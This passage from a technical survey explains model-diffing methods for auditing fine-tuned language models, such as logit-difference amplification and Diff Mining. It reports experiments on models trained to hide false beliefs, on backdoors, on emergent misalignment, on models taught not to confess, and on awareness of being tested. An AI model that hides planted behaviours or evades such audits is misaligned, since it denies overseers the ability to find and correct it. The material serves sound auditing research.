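Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate", which matches the belief that reward models favour recipes containing it. Other texts revealed other beliefs. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. However, the researchers matched the tokens against a list of beliefs they already had. An auditor without that list could learn a topic from "chocolate", but not what the model does with it.

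They also compared Diff Mining with the activation difference lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It compares the models' internal activations instead of their outputs. On a small Qwen model trained on false baking facts, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the lens did, whether the training data contained only those facts or also included up to twice as much ordinary text.

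### Generating from the difference

An auditor can also sample from an exaggerated version of the change. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, defines

amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before),

where α is positive and "before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning. This is the token-by-token extrapolation from the previous section, with λ = 1 + α.

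In its main experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, to imitate a dataset with a small amount of bad material. Training on bad advice in one field can make a model give harmful answers in others, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. When a user said they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with λ = 1.3 raised this to once in 30. Across datasets with different shares of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common. In a separate test on a model with a backdoor, λ = 2 raised the rate of the backdoor phrase on prompts without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

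*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to recover facts, in a method called contrastive decoding diffing. The method starts from an empty text or a single word such as "The", without chat formatting, so the model has to supply the topic. It sets λ to 2 and considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's top choice.

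The method was tested on 20 models, made by training each of four starting models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on each of five sets of false facts. A language model summarised 50 outputs from each, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two exact details, such as a drug's name or a vote count. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. The activation difference lens, which needs access to the models' internals, averaged 2.4.

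The next table shows how amplification and the cutoff affect the average score for the smallest and largest models.

| Setting | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (ordinary sampling), with cutoff | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| λ = 2, with cutoff | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| λ = 3, no cutoff | 3.02 | 4.36 |
| λ = 11, no cutoff | 2.78 | 3.27 |

Amplification matters most for the large model. Without the cutoff, implausible tokens with large ratios dominate on the small model. But the cutoff seems to exclude some tokens that convey the planted facts on the large model, so no single setting suits both.

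### Why an amplified rate is not the normal rate

Under the exact extrapolated target with λ = 2, a behaviour's probability is proportional to its normal rate times w. The table shows three behaviours, each in a separate model whose other responses have ratios close to 1.

| Normal rate | Rate under the reference | w | Rate at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 50% |
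| 5% | 5% | 1 | 5% |

Users would encounter the first two behaviours equally often, but amplification makes one fifty times as common as the other. It leaves the third unchanged, although users would encounter it most often.

Goodfire warns that the method overestimates frequency, as it did in another of the company's experiments. A small OLMo model never complied with a certain harmful request before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When that stage was only 5% complete, ordinary sampling produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts. Amplification with λ = 21 revealed the change early, but it produced compliance once in 25 attempts, four times the final rate.

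Amplified output is also a poor guide to what the training data contained. Brzozowski and colleagues repeatedly found an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, in their amplified outputs. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused this character across unrelated subjects. In four of the five sets of documents, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and 14% to 48% of the outputs. In the baking set, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the outputs.

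Once amplification has revealed a behaviour, the auditor can sample from the normal model to measure how often it occurs, although a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires tens of thousands of samples. The auditor could instead reuse the amplified model's outputs through importance sampling, because they know each token's probability under both models, but the weights would have the variance problems described earlier.

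### How exact must the reference be?

Perplexity differencing mostly kept its advantage on AuditBench when the reference was OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which comes from a different family and is a tenth the size of the audited models. With such a reference, the log-ratio includes the ordinary difference between the two models as well as what fine-tuning changed. Suppose that ordinary difference varies by about 20 nats from one completion to the next. A planted sentence whose log-probability rose by 100 nats in fine-tuning will still rank near the top, but a change of 10 nats will be lost in the variation. A rough reference is therefore enough to detect a planted change that is large compared with this variation, but measuring the change requires the actual starting checkpoint, because any other reference adds the ordinary difference between the models to the result.

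Comparing a fine-tuned model with an unrelated reference model also can't show that fine-tuning caused a difference. In a perplexity differencing comparison of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with its own base model, many of the top-ranked completions used Chinese legal and political language, which is evidence that post-training made such language more likely. The same completions could rank highly with OLMo as the reference even if Qwen's base model already used such language.

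Other substitutes for the starting checkpoint have worked too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) amplifies logit differences on AuditBench and reports that the method still works when a reference with a safety prompt replaces the base model. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training. Although the difference also included all of chat training, their agent identified the planted facts about as well as it did with the starting checkpoint. Their method uses activations, so this is only indirect evidence about log-ratios.

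### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The ratio can also show whether an input resembles the fine-tuning data. If a developer fine-tunes a model on legal documents, a new legal document should have a high w and a recipe a low one. If the developer knew the true distributions of familiar and unfamiliar text, the ratio between them would be the best possible test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the fine-tuned model to approximate the distribution of familiar text and the pretrained model to approximate that of unfamiliar text.

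The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned only on the familiar text. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar text looks less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Probability alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Requests an assistant supports | Requests it does not support | 0.821 | 0.917 |
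| Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

In the first row, probability alone gets almost every comparison backwards because the newsgroup posts are much longer and long texts have low probabilities. Both models have this length bias, so the ratio removes it. The ratio does worse on text messages, where spammers misspell words to evade filters. Such text is unlikely under both models, so the pretrained model approximates the distribution of spam poorly. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on spam, the score rose to 1.000.

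Short questions are harder to tell apart. With a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone scored 0.21 at separating reading-comprehension questions from mathematics problems, while the ratio for the model's answer given the question scored 0.74. With a legal model, the ratio for the answer given the question scored 0.39 on reading-comprehension questions, while the ratio for the answer without the question scored 0.91. Only the ratio for the answer without the question did better than guessing in every test.

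### Planted changes and natural ones

Most of these successes come from models with deliberately planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues argue that training on a narrow subject makes a model carry that subject into unrelated text. Their agent identified the general subject of training for 91% of 33 such models. It mostly failed when the training data included an equal amount of ordinary text, and chat training left few or no traces. Diff Mining worked better on mixed data, but that comparison also used planted facts, in this case about baking.

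How a behaviour is trained into a model also affects how often auditors find it. Across AuditBench's original tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and then more thoroughly taught not to confess. Finding nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no planted behaviour.

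Less evidence comes from ordinary training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes amplifying the differences between that model and two others, an earlier snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, the amplified model's responses mentioned being tested more often and earlier. They were also blunter, and sometimes rude. Ordinary training produced these changes, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses already mentioned being tested in over 80% of such scenarios without amplification, so the method only exaggerated a visible behaviour.

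Large ratios on rare tokens may also be noise. For a model trained to love cats, Diff Mining listed "kitten" and "furry" but also fragments of computer code such as ".CompareTag". In the test with 52 false beliefs, digits and prepositions appeared among the top tokens. Training barely constrains very small probabilities, so they can change a lot as a side effect. Averaging over many texts removes a token that rises only occasionally, but not one that rises everywhere. An auditor could check for such tokens by fine-tuning the same starting model on unrelated data and discarding any that rise there too.
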